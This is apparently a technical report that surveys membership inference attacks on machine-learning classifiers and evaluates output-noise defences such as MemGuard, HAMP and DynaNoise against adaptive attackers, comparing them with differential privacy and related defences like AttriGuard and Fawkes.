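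For Location, the calculation gives 1 / 1.6032, so 62.4% of correctly labelled records are members. Incorrectly labelled records are all non-members, because the model labelled every member correctly. The attack therefore gives certainty only when it rules out membership, which makes it a weak threat to members by the near-certainty standard of Jebreel and colleagues.

The result also depends on the balanced test set. If a share *q* of the records are members, the accuracy of the gap attack is *q* times the training accuracy plus (1 − *q*) times the test error. With 10% members, the attack is 45.7% accurate on Location, while calling every record a non-member would be right 90% of the time. The work of Bentley and colleagues implies that the gap attack on Location beats this constant answer only when more than 37.6% of the records are members. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* defends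 the balanced assumption with the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies and wants to find out which. An attacker checking names from the general population would have a much harder task.

### Confidence masking

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* introduces the term "confidence masking" for defences that hide the membership information in the scores but have little effect on the predicted labels. The name is modelled on gradient masking, in which a defence against adversarial examples hides the gradients that attackers use but leaves the model almost as easy to fool. MemGuard is a clear case because it preserves every label. The paper also applies the term to rounding the scores, returning only the few largest, and prediction purification, which passes each confidence vector through a second model trained to remove information from it.

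Adversarial regularisation works during training, but it belongs to the same group because it leaves most of the train-test gap in place. These defences all act on the scores and do little to reduce the overfitting that the labels reveal.

One proposed test for masking compares a score-based attack with the gap attack. A confidence vector always contains the predicted label, so an attacker who knows the true label can always use the vector to run the gap attack. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack on a defended model, it has failed to use information that is still in the vector.

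### What processing can and cannot remove

Any rule that turns one confidence vector into another is a form of processing, and processing cannot increase TV. For a function *f* applied to the outputs *X* of members and *Y* of non-members,

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(f(X),f(Y)\right)\le\mathrm{TV}(X,Y)$$

This result, known as the data processing inequality, favours the defender. Noise may help a particular attack classifier, but it cannot raise the accuracy of the best attack above its accuracy on the original scores. The guarantee holds only if the noise depends on nothing but the vector and random numbers unrelated to membership. If the owner checked the training list before choosing the noise, the noise could reveal which records were members.

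Mahloujifar and colleagues also note that a one-to-one change leaves TV unchanged, because an attacker can undo it. Suppose the owner halves every logit before applying softmax. The vector (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) becomes (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), a distortion of about 0.32, above the budget of 0.28 in the earlier example. An attacker who knows this can recover the original by squaring each score and dividing by the sum of the squares, so the change makes the scores less useful to ordinary users without adding any privacy against that attacker.

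If the owner also adds a little random noise, the attacker still recovers something close to the original scores and loses little information. Rounding has a similar weakness when the scores of members and non-members differ by more than the rounding step. Distortion therefore measures what users lose, and a large value is not evidence that members are better protected. A defence with zero distortion gives no protection, but two defences with the same distortion can leave very different values of TV.

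How much membership information the noise must hide depends on how the model was trained. Aubinais and colleagues proved that, for regression models that predict a continuous quantity, a simple threshold on the loss distinguishes members from non-members almost perfectly as the training loss approaches zero. For models that depend on the data only through averages, they proved under mild conditions that the best attack's advantage shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of training records. Neither result directly covers the classifiers in the MemGuard tests, but together they suggest that reducing overfitting leaves less membership information for the noise to hide.

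### Why the attacker moves last

The owner has to choose a defence before releasing any scores. The attacker can study the defence and then choose an attack. An owner who plans for this looks for the noise rule *M* that does best against the attacker's best reply:

$$\min_M\max_A\ \text{accuracy}(A,M)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\min_M\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

MemGuard solves an easier problem, in which *A* is fixed in advance as the defence classifier. For each attack, there may be noise that defeats it, even if no single rule for choosing noise defeats every attack. Noise that defeats the defence classifier is supposed to transfer to other attacks, but the evidence for transfer comes mostly from models that nobody trained in response to the adversarial examples.

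Jia and colleagues aimed for 0.5 so that an attacker could not gain by reversing the defence classifier's answers. By the same reasoning, a defence should also account for an attacker who trains a new classifier on noisy vectors.

Song and Mittal argue that a fair test must let the attacker choose an attack after learning what the defence is. In their method, the attacker trains shadow models, applies the owner's defence to them, and learns the attack rule from the defended vectors. This approximates the best attack against the defence, because the rule depends on which noisy vectors are more common among members than non-members. They consider the two adaptive attacks in the MemGuard tests inadequate because neither learned from vectors produced by the complete defence.

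The informed attacker also relies on a kind of transfer. Without the owner's defence classifier, the attacker has to train a copy, and the noise on the shadow model may differ from the noise on the target. Keeping the defence classifier secret can make the attack harder, but the copy only has to produce noisy vectors that differ between members and non-members in roughly the same way as the target's.

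### Which of the defenders' replies survive

Real attackers may be weaker than the best possible one, because they have to estimate *P* and *Q* from limited data and some will not know a defence is in place. This reply is sound for an owner who is mainly worried about casual attackers using standard tools. It does not defend the original claim, because Jia and colleagues set out to resist attackers who know how MemGuard works.

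An attacker may also lack the true label, which the gap attack requires. Someone with a patient's scan, for example, might not know the diagnosis. But when the record includes the label, as when a hospital file lists the procedure, anyone with the record has the label too. This reply therefore removes the label floor in some applications, but it doesn't affect the two-point example, where the attacker uses only the scores.

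Limiting the number of queries helps less. The gap attack sends one query per record, and an attacker who trains on defended shadow models does nearly all the work offline. The only attacks a limit could obstruct are label-only attacks that send many altered copies of the same record.

Jia and Gong defend against a fixed classifier because defending against the best attack takes too much computing time. They add that faster approximations either distort the data heavily or have no guaranteed limit on the distortion. This is a good reason to use a simpler method, but it does not weaken the attacker's best response. The attacker's problem is also much easier than the owner's, because the attacker can approximate that response by solving an ordinary two-class classification task.

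Similarly, their objection that differential privacy reduces usefulness too much may justify accepting a weaker defence, but it doesn't give that defence the guarantee it lacks. Later work has also proved stronger guarantees for differential privacy at the same loss of usefulness. For one setting of DP-SGD with a privacy parameter ε of 4, an earlier method of calculation limited the attacker's advantage only to about 0.97. Mahloujifar and colleagues lowered the limit to about 0.36, which means an accuracy of at most 68%. This limit applies to every attack on the trained model, including those that use labels or repeated queries, because everything the model returns is computed from the model itself.

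Jia and Gong also expect owners to respond to new attacks by adding new noise. An owner can do this for future queries but cannot take back vectors an attacker has already saved. If the attacker then sends the same record again, the old and new vectors together reveal at least as much as either alone.

The suggestion to craft noise on several defence classifiers is more convincing. With three classes, the vectors that leave one classifier undecided usually form a curve, and the curves of two different classifiers may cross at a single point. Noise that left both undecided would then have to move members and non-members with the same predicted label to that point, which would remove the difference in their scores. With 100 classes, the owner might need up to 99 sufficiently different classifiers to get this result, and the required distortion could be large. The method can reduce TV, but it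 cannot lower the label floor.

The strongest reply is that partial protection is still worth having. The argument does not rule out using noise to remove whatever the scores reveal beyond the labels, and Song and Mittal agree that MemGuard gives a limited reduction even against their attacks. The possible benefit varies widely between models. Bentley and colleagues compared the gap attack's expected precision with the precision that Shokri and colleagues had measured for the shadow-model attack. The two differed by less than 0.03 on five of nine datasets, so a defence that left the labels unchanged could have achieved little there. On the 100-class purchase data, the gap attack's precision was 0.603 and the shadow-model attack's was 0.935, so hiding the scores could have made a large difference.

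## The case for changed scores as one layer of protection

Changing the scores does not stop attacks that use only the predicted labels, so an owner can also train the target classifier to treat members and non-members more alike, and change the scores only to hide the remaining differences. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) takes this approach with a defence called HAMP. HAMP has no defence classifier, so its protection does not depend on transfer.

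### How HAMP works

Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Chen and Pattabiraman attribute much of a model's overconfidence on members to these labels. HAMP changes the training in two ways and then replaces the scores.

1. The owner swaps each hard label for a soft label, which gives the correct class a probability *p* and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The owner sets *p* so that the label's normalised entropy is at least a chosen value γ. With three classes and γ = 0.95, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.494, 0.253, 0.253). With ten classes, the correct class gets only about 0.27.
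2. The owner trains the model to match the soft labels *y′*, with an extra reward for uncertain predictions. For each record, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(y'\,\|\,F(x)\right)-\alpha H\left(F(x)\right)$$

where KL measures how far the confidence vector *F*(*x*) is from the soft label, *H* is the vector's entropy, and α sets the size of the reward.

3. For each query, the owner also runs the model on a random input, such as an image of random pixels, which usually produces an unsure prediction. HAMP returns the scores from the random input, rearranged to match the rank order of the real ones. If the real vector is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random input gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

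After the third step, the returned vector reveals nothing about the record except the order of the classes. This holds for every attack classifier, including one trained on HAMP's own outputs. Repeating a query does not help the attacker either, because the numbers come from a new random input and the order stays the same. But the order can reveal more than the label alone, since ten classes have ten possible labels and more than 3.6 million possible orders.

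This protection distorts the scores that ordinary users see. The distortion in the example is 0.70, and HAMP sets no limit on it. A doctor could still see which diagnosis the model ranks first, but not whether the model is nearly certain or almost guessing. Chen and Pattabiraman accept that the scores may become less useful.

### Reported protection and speed

Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP on five datasets with nine attacks, including LiRA. They assumed a strong attacker who knows half of the members and trains shadow models with the complete defence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the most successful attack on each dataset found an average of 13.48% of members without a defence, 6.7% with MemGuard and 0.8% with HAMP. HAMP lowered test accuracy by 0.46 percentage points on average and by 1.1 at most.

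HAMP's training also reduces what the labels reveal, which MemGuard cannot do. The next table shows how well the gap attack would do on a balanced set, calculated from the reported training and test accuracies.

| Dataset | Train-test gap, no defence or MemGuard | Train-test gap, HAMP | Gap attack, no defence or MemGuard | Gap attack, HAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location30 | 42.2 | 21.9 | 71.1% | 61.0% |
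| CIFAR-100 | 26.7 | 9.5 | 63.3% | 54.8% |
| Texas100 | 22.0 | 14.2 | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| Purchase100 | 18.5 | 10.0 | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 56.0% | 54.8% |

Chen and Pattabiraman also measured each part of HAMP separately on Purchase100. The best attack found 14.37% of members in the undefended model, 8.51% when HAMP changed only the outputs, 1.86% when it changed only the training, and 0.40% when it did both. Most of the reduction came from the training, but replacing the scores as well cut the share of members still found by nearly four fifths. This is good evidence for using output changes as a second layer, though it gives fairly little support for relying on them alone.

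HAMP is also much faster than MemGuard because it needs only one extra prediction and a sort. It added 0.04 to 0.38 milliseconds to each prediction, while MemGuard added 335 to 392 milliseconds. Forough and Haddadi (2025) measured a smaller difference in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, where a prediction took 0.14 milliseconds without a defence, 0.28 with HAMP and 28.1 with MemGuard. An owner could narrow the difference by shortening MemGuard's search, as SIGuard's developers did.

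### A stronger test of HAMP

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, rebuilt HAMP and tested it on CIFAR-10. They tuned it for the most privacy possible with test accuracy of at least 88%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found only 2.1% of members. LiRA did much better when given the real scores, so most of the protection against it came from the output step.

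They then tried a label-only attack, which checks whether the model correctly labels 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image. It found about 6% of members, almost three times as many as LiRA. The output step had hidden the evidence LiRA relies on, but the labels still contained similar evidence.

These results seem to conflict with the Purchase100 experiment, where the training gave most of the protection. The dataset may explain part of the difference, because in the table above HAMP's training narrows the train-test gap least on CIFAR-10, which leaves more for the output step to hide. The attacks differed too. Chen and Pattabiraman had also tried label-only attacks, but their most successful attack on any dataset found only 1.2% of members.

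HAMP protected unusual records much less well. When Aerni and colleagues attacked only images they had deliberately mislabelled, they found about 30% to 70% of the members, depending on which of three defences they tested. HAMP leaked the least of the empirical defences in their study, so its rate was probably near the bottom of that range. An owner could still reasonably use HAMP to protect most records fairly well, but it is a poor choice if they have to protect every record.

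### Adding random noise to the outputs

Three recent defences add random noise to a trained model's outputs, without retraining it or using a defence classifier. Forough and Haddadi compare theirs, DynaNoise, directly with MemGuard and HAMP. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for models that predict whether code has a security flaw. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that flag harmful conversations or users in distress.

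| Defence | Change to the outputs | Was the attack adapted? | Can labels change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaNoise (Forough and Haddadi) | Gaussian noise on the logits, with more for confident predictions | No, the shadow models had no defence | Yes |
| NMID (Liao and colleagues) | Hides the largest logit, caps extreme losses and adds Gaussian noise to both | Apparently not, since the paper mentions no noise on the shadow model's outputs | No, the owner fixes the label first |
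| Laplace noise (Hughes and colleagues) | Laplace noise on the logits | No, the same attack ran again on noisy outputs | Yes |

DynaNoise measures how confident a prediction is with *R*, which is 1 minus the normalised entropy. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_0^2\left(1+\lambda R\right)$$

to each logit, divides the results by a temperature *T* above 1, and applies softmax. For the two scans at the start of the report, with vectors (0.991, 0.007, 0.002) and (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), *R* is about 0.95 and 0.24. If σ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 2, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.85 for the confident scan and 0.61 for the other. The confident scan still almost never changes its label, because its top logit leads by 5. The other scan's top logit leads by only 1, so the second class overtakes it about 12% of the time.

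On CIFAR-10, six attacks had accuracies between 61% and 64% without a defence. DynaNoise reduced these to between 50% and 53%, and MemGuard to between 58% and 62%. DynaNoise lowered test accuracy by less than one point. HAMP lowered it by 4.5 points and reduced every attack's accuracy to exactly 50%.

Much of this apparent protection may come from testing with attacks that were not adapted to the defence. One attack labels a record a member if its top score is above 0.9. A temperature of 3 lowers the confident scan's top score from 0.991 to about 0.755, so this attack would miss it even with no noise. An attacker who knows the temperature can reverse the change, as with the halved logits described earlier. This is a serious concern because Forough and Haddadi found that raising the temperature reduced attack accuracy more clearly than adding noise did. The attack accuracies of exactly 50%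 against HAMP probably have a similar cause, because a rule that gives every record the same answer is right exactly half the time on a balanced set.

Confidence is also an imperfect guide to which records need noise. Hughes and colleagues found that membership was easiest to infer for records that were ambiguous to a separate classifier. If a model is confident about such a record, it has probably memorised it. But a model can be just as confident about an easy record it has never seen, and DynaNoise would add just as much noise there for little benefit.

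NMID sets the largest logit to zero, limits extreme loss values, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 10. Liao and colleagues measured attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. For one attack that used the logits, the top score and the loss, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.777 with MemGuard and to 0.623 with the strongest version of NMID.

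The undefended result is hard to explain. The loss can be computed from the logits and the true label, so adding it gives the attacker no new information except the correct label. Yet attacks that used only the logits performed close to chance, and adding the loss made them almost perfect, even though the models were accurate on new code. Something peculiar about the experiment may have caused this, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

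NMID's design is also questionable. The owner fixes the predicted label before adding noise, so the returned scores can contradict it. With logits of 3 and 1, for example, hiding the larger one by setting it to 0 makes the other class look more likely. If the noise is large enough to make the scores nearly useless, the owner could return only the label. Most users also don't need the loss, which the owner can compute only with the true label.

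Hughes and colleagues tested Laplace noise with scales from 0.01 to 1. Their attack picks out ambiguous records and compares the target's confidence in the true label with a reference model's. Scales of up to 0.1 lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and classification accuracy by less than one point. A scale of 0.5 lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for one small language model. The noise is useful protection against an attacker who sends each query once, but an attacker who averages repeated answers would do better.

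### Why noise on one answer is not differential privacy

Laplace noise is a standard tool of differential privacy, but adding it to an answer does not automatically give the training set a guarantee. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, use the usual definition. A procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of outcomes *E*,

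$$\Pr\left[A(D)\in E\right]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\left[A(D')\in E\right]+\delta$$

To protect the training set, *A* has to include both the training and the answers the owner releases. When δ is 0, an attack on a balanced set can be at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε) accurate, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1.

To work out how much noise this requires, the owner has to know the sensitivity, which is the most an answer could change if one record were missing from the training set. If the logits can change by at most Δ in total, adding Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each of them gives a guarantee of ε for one answer. But ordinary training doesn't put a useful limit on Δ.

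Suppose someone mislabels a record in a two-class dataset. A model trained on the record gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95, and a model trained without it gives 0.02. The wrong label's logit minus the correct label's is 2.94 in the first case and −3.89 in the second. Even with Laplace noise of scale 1, the largest that Hughes and colleagues tested, an attacker who knew both values could tell the two cases apart about 96% of the time from a single answer.

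Forough and Haddadi compare their confidence measure to sensitivity, but they acknowledge that DynaNoise has no formal guarantee. Their measure describes the model the owner trained. Sensitivity also depends on the models the owner would have trained without each record, so it cannot be determined from one model's confidence.

Repeated queries weaken the protection further. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores gives the difference between their noisy logits, and an attacker can average that difference over many answers. With 100 independent answers, the typical error falls to a tenth. Forough and Haddadi assume that repeated queries are rare, and suggest storing each noisy answer and returning it again. This prevents averaging, as does MemGuard's permanent choice for each record. But a different query can still reveal something new about the same training records, so the owner has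 to count those queries too.

### Private prediction

Private prediction methods meet both conditions by limiting each record's influence on an answer and counting the answers. A simple version uses voting.

1. The owner divides the training records into separate groups, placing each record without looking at the others.
2. The owner trains one model on each group, so a record can influence only one model.
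3. For each query, every model votes for a class.
4. The owner adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each class's vote count and returns the class with the highest noisy count.
5. The owner adds ε to a running total and stops answering new queries when the total reaches a fixed limit.

Removing one record can change at most one vote. A changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2 and each answer has a guarantee of ε. The guarantee holds against every attack classifier and covers the label as well as the scores.

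With 250 models and ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 20. If the top class leads the runner-up by 140 votes, the noise reverses their order and changes the label only about 0.2% of the time. If the lead is 20 votes, this happens about 28% of the time.

The owner can also return scores by averaging the 250 confidence vectors and adding Laplace noise of scale 0.08 to each average score. One record can change the averages by at most 2/250, or 0.008, in total, so this noise gives the same guarantee. The owner can then clip the scores and rescale them to sum to 1 without weakening the guarantee. With three classes, the expected distortion before rescaling is about 0.24, similar to some of the MemGuard budgets. With 100 classes it is about 8, which would make the scores useless.

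The number of queries is a tighter restriction. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate answers add up. At 0.1 per answer, an attacker's accuracy is limited to 73.1% after ten answers, but the limit rises to over 99% after 50. More precise accounting can allow more answers within the same limit, and repeating a stored answer adds nothing to the total. But the owner has to count new queries from all users together, because several users could combine their answers.

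PATE, a well-known method of this kind, limits the number of private queries. The owner uses noisy votes to label a limited set of public records, trains a new model on those records, and releases only that model. Users can query it as often as they like, because its training used nothing private except the noisy votes. However, the owner needs suitable public data. SELENA, one of the defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, uses a similar group of models without public data or noise, but it lacks PATE's privacy guarantee.

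DP-SGD needs no query limit, because its guarantee covers the trained model. Either way, the owner has to accept that protecting the training data can change some labels. MemGuard and NMID always return the label chosen by an ordinary model, and HAMP returns its model's full ranking of the classes, so adding more noise to their scores cannot give them the same guarantee.

Voting also requires a lot of data. The Location target in the MemGuard tests had 1,000 training records, so splitting them among 250 models would give each model four. An owner with so little data could use fewer models, but then each vote would count for more and the noise would change more labels.

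## Does the noise still work on an attacker the defender did not foresee?

An owner with a finished model and too little data for private prediction may have only noise to rely on. That noise has to work on attacks the owner never tested. This is the first point on which supporters and critics of the defence predict different results. Jia and colleagues expect that noise which leaves their defence classifier undecided will mislead most attack classifiers. Song and Mittal expect that an attacker who knows the defence will do much better than the original tests suggest.

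### Four simple rules

Most attacks in the original MemGuard tests used neural networks. A network with too few layers or a bad learning rate can miss evidence of membership, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Song and Mittal used four rules that avoid this problem. For a confidence vector *s* and a record whose true class is *y*, each rule labels the record a member if its condition holds:

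$$\begin{aligned}\text{Correctness:}\quad & \arg\max_i s_i=y\\ \text{Confidence:}\quad & s_y\ge\tau_y\\ \text{Entropy:}\quad & -\sum_i s_i\log s_i\le\hat\tau_y\\ \text{Modified entropy:}\quad & -(1-s_y)\log s_y-\sum_{i\neq y}s_i\log(1-s_i)\le\check\tau_y\end{aligned}$$

The correctness rule is the gap attack. The other three rules compare a number with a threshold τ, and each class has its own threshold because a model can be more confident about some classes than others. On one undefended Texas100 model, separate thresholds for each class raised the accuracy of the confidence rule from 64.7% to 67.8%.

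Song and Mittal introduced modified entropy because plain entropy ignores which class is correct. For the vector (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), plain entropy is 0.39 whether the prediction is right or wrong. Modified entropy is 0.02 if the first class is correct and 4.55 if the second is, so a confident wrong prediction no longer looks like a prediction on a member.

The attacker sets the thresholds on a shadow model that uses the owner's defence, because the noise alters the confidence values. In the earlier example, MemGuard changed (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), which raised the plain entropy from 0.39 to 0.91. An attacker who had learned a threshold of 0.5 from an undefended shadow model would miss this member.

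### Results under MemGuard

Song and Mittal trained new target classifiers on Texas100 and on Location30, the Location data from the original tests. Both classifiers labelled almost every member correctly, but their accuracy on new records was only 60.7% for Location30 and 51.8% for Texas100.

| Attack | Location30, no defence | Location30, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
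| Best attack in the original tests | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Correctness | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Confidence | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Entropy | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Modified entropy | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |

Against MemGuard, the best rule was 69.1% accurate on Location30 and 74.2% on Texas100, far above the 50.1% and 50.3% in the original tests.

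Almost all of this accuracy comes from the predicted labels. With the defence, the confidence rule beat the correctness rule by only 0.4 points on Location30 and did slightly worse on Texas100. Without the defence, modified entropy beat the correctness rule by 9.4 points on Location30 and 5.2 on Texas100. The noise therefore removed nearly all the advantage that these rules gained from using the scores as well as the label.

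The example vector shows how this happens. Once the noise has changed it to (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), a right prediction gives the true class a score of 0.62 and a modified entropy of 0.27. A wrong prediction gives a score of at most 0.25 and a modified entropy of at least 1.66. If most noisy vectors look like this one, the best threshold separates right predictions from wrong ones, and both rules become the correctness rule.

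An attack that uses plain entropy has no such fallback, because entropy ignores the true label (which the attacker uses only to choose the threshold). The attack's accuracy fell to 52.1% on Location30 and 54.6% on Texas100. The Location30 model has only 1,000 members, so chance could explain part of the 2.1 points above random guessing. The 4.6 points on Texas100, where the model has 10,000 members, are harder to attribute to chance and suggest that the noisy scores still contain a little information about membership.

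These results favor MemGuard. Its noise was not designed for these four rules, and Song and Mittal fitted the thresholds to it, but it still removed most of the advantage that the scores gave the attacker. The theory of transfer predicts roughly this for attack classifiers that all treat high confidence as a sign of membership.

But Jia and colleagues had claimed that MemGuard reduces attacks to random guessing, which is false for any attacker who knows the true label. MemGuard cut the best attack's lead over random guessing from 31.1 to 19.1 points on Location30, and only from 29.4 to 24.2 on Texas100. An owner who trusted the reported attack accuracy of 50.3% would have thought the Texas100 model leaked almost nothing, when an attacker could reach 74.2% with a single query per record.

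### What the original tests missed

Song and Mittal point out that four of the six original attackers did not know about the defence. The other two knew the owner would add noise but not how the owner would compute it. One relied on rounding, which does little against large noise, and the other on adversarial training, which generalises badly to new vectors.

This diagnosis is right about the tests, but it explains only part of the difference in the results. The original attackers mainly lacked the true label. The correctness rule, which uses that label but needs no shadow model or knowledge of MemGuard, came within 0.4 points of the best rule that Song and Mittal fitted to the defence.

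Threshold rules also only partly test what an informed attacker can do, because each one reduces the whole vector to a single number and can miss other patterns, such as a difference between the second and third scores. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the stronger attacks that Chen and Pattabiraman tuned to the complete defence still found about half as many members under MemGuard as without it. The correctness rule cannot work at such a low rate, because it accepts every non-member that the model labels correctly. These attackers must therefore have used other evidence, from either the noisy scores or the labels of altered copies of each record.

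Song and Mittal found a similar problem with adversarial regularisation, which misled its built-in attack classifier but was less effective against other attacks. Its designers had reported attack accuracies of 51.6% on purchase data and 51.0% on Texas100. The simple rules reached 59.5% and 58.6%, which is 1.4 and 3.5 points more than correctness alone.

### An attack with no classifier to fool

Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons*, introduced an attack that differs much more from MemGuard's defence classifier. Their method, BlindMI, uses no shadow model and, in its main version, no trained attack classifier. It compares groups of confidence vectors:

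1. The attacker makes a few records that are almost certainly non-members, for example by altering existing images, and sends them to the target classifier. About 20 extra queries are enough.
2. The attacker measures the distance between the vectors for these records and the vectors for the records under test.
3. The attacker moves one test record into the non-member group and measures the distance again. If the distance has grown, the record is probably a non-member and stays there. If it has shrunk, the record is probably a member and goes back.
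4. The attacker repeats this until no move increases the distance, and labels the remaining test records as members.

The method works because removing a non-member from a mixed group leaves a larger share of members, which makes the group less like the known non-members.

Hui and colleagues, including Neil Gong, who had helped design MemGuard, ran BlindMI and several older attacks against the original MemGuard code on CH-MNIST, with distortion budgets from 0 to 1. The attacks that used the true label generally did best, which agrees with Song and Mittal's results on two other datasets. An attack that combined the two highest scores with the true label beat the gap attack at small budgets, but this advantage disappeared as the noise grew.

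BlindMI beat all of these attacks, including the gap attack. Hui and colleagues explain that the noise can leave members and non-members on different parts of the defence classifier's boundary. The three-class example showed that this is possible, and BlindMI's results are evidence that it happens in practice.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because Hui and colleagues measured attacks by F1, an average of precision and recall that gives more weight to the lower of the two. On a balanced set, an attacker who calls every record a member gets an F1 of 66.7%. On CH-MNIST without a defence, the gap attack scored 70.9% and BlindMI scored 77.2%. If the set was balanced, the attacks' precision and recall imply accuracies of about 59% and 71%, so a small difference in F1 can correspond to a large difference in accuracy.

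### A recent case from language models

Defences in other areas have also lost much of their effect once attackers adapted. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) studies tokenizers, which split text into pieces before a language model processes it. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains strings that were common in its training text, so if it includes a string that is frequent on one website but rare elsewhere, that site was probably in the training text.

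The researchers tested several ways of hiding this evidence, mostly with vocabularies of 200,000 entries. They measured attacks by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and their best attack scored 0.875 when no defence was used.

| Defence | AUC of the first attack | AUC of the best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most revealing strings | 0.548 | 0.694 |
| Remove strings that occur fewer than 64 times | 0.609 | 0.761 |

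The first defence removes strings from the vocabulary, so text that used them breaks into more pieces. This happens more often to text from member websites, and an attacker who measured the fragmentation recovered much of the lost signal. Attackers who only reweighted their original evidence did less well, with an AUC of 0.653.

Raising the cut-off from 64 to 256 occurrences lowered the adapted attack's score to about 0.591, but it also removed roughly 115,000 strings. The defences reduced the leak even against adapted attackers, as MemGuard does. These tokenizer defences do not use adversarial examples, so the study provides no direct evidence about transfer. It does support the more general point that testing a defence with an attack designed before it can seriously underestimate the remaining leak.

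### Private attributes and AttriGuard

The defense most similar to MemGuard has a better record. In *AttriGuard* (2018), Jia and Gong tried to stop attackers from using a person's ratings of mobile apps to infer which of 25 cities the person lived in. The defender adds or changes a few ratings to mislead their own classifier, and expects the changes to mislead the attacker's classifier too.

Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time. Without the defence, ordinary attack classifiers reached 39% to 44% accuracy. When the defender changed three or four ratings per user on average, several attacks fell below 10%.

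The noise transferred better when the attacker and defender used the same type of model. The defender normally used logistic regression, and attackers who also used it lost accuracy fastest. When the defender switched to a neural network, the noise worked better against neural networks. Differences in training data mattered less. With a budget of four changed ratings, a neural network attack was about 10% accurate when both sides trained on the same users and below 15% when they had no users in common.

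Four of the attacks were adaptive. In one, the attacker trained a neural network on ratings to which AttriGuard had already added noise, but it did hardly any better than an ordinary network. In another, the attacker tried to remove the noise by rebuilding each person's ratings from a small number of common patterns. This attack resisted the defence best, but its accuracy was only 27% before any noise was added and approached 10% as the noise increased.

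Training on noisy data is close to what Song and Mittal recommend, so this is evidence that crafted noise can survive some adaptation. However, Jia and Gong chose the attacks on their own defence and acknowledge that a better way of detecting the noise might defeat it. AttriGuard also has an advantage over MemGuard because it can change any of the ratings the attacker uses. MemGuard must keep the predicted label unchanged, and most of its remaining leak comes from that label.

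### Photographs and Fawkes

Fawkes protects people from face recognition systems that companies train on photographs from the web. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how a user adds small changes, called a cloak, to each photo before posting it. The cloak moves the photo *x* towards a photo *x*_T of someone else, as measured by a feature extractor Φ, a network that turns faces into lists of numbers:

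$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\left(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here δ is the cloak and ρ limits how visible it may be. A recognition system trained on cloaked photos associates the user with the wrong features, so it fails to recognise the user in ordinary photos. The user does not know which extractor the company has, so Fawkes depends on transfer, as MemGuard does. Unlike MemGuard's noise, the cloak alters the data that the company's model learns from, not the photos it later has to recognise.

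Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection regardless of how the company trained its system, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They also found that the protection held against several ways of detecting or disrupting the cloaks, but acknowledged that a company with many uncloaked photos of a user could weaken it.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) re-tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. The table shows how well the tools worked against recognition models whose builders had not tried to resist them.

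| Tool and release date | Models it misled | Models it did not mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3, July 2020 | WebFace, which it was built to mislead | Every other model tested |
| LowKey, January 2021 | All the standard models, including MagFace | CLIP, adapted to faces |
| Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 | Celeb1M, which it was built to mislead, and several older models | MagFace and CLIP, adapted to faces |

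The first version of Fawkes barely transferred, even to models that already existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues emphasise time, because a company can keep old photos and wait for a model that the cloaks do not fool. They tested this separately on ordinary image classifiers, where adversarial examples crafted on a group of 2015 models worked well on other models of that period but hardly at all on much later ones. Time does not fully explain the results for faces, because MagFace and CLIP both came out before Fawkes 1.0. New training methods probably matter more than a model's date.

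Companies did not have to wait if they adapted their models to the cloaks. The researchers used the public tools to cloak photos of other people, then trained a model on the cloaked and uncloaked versions together. Before this training, the cloaks had raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, the model made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else. A separate detector recognised cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

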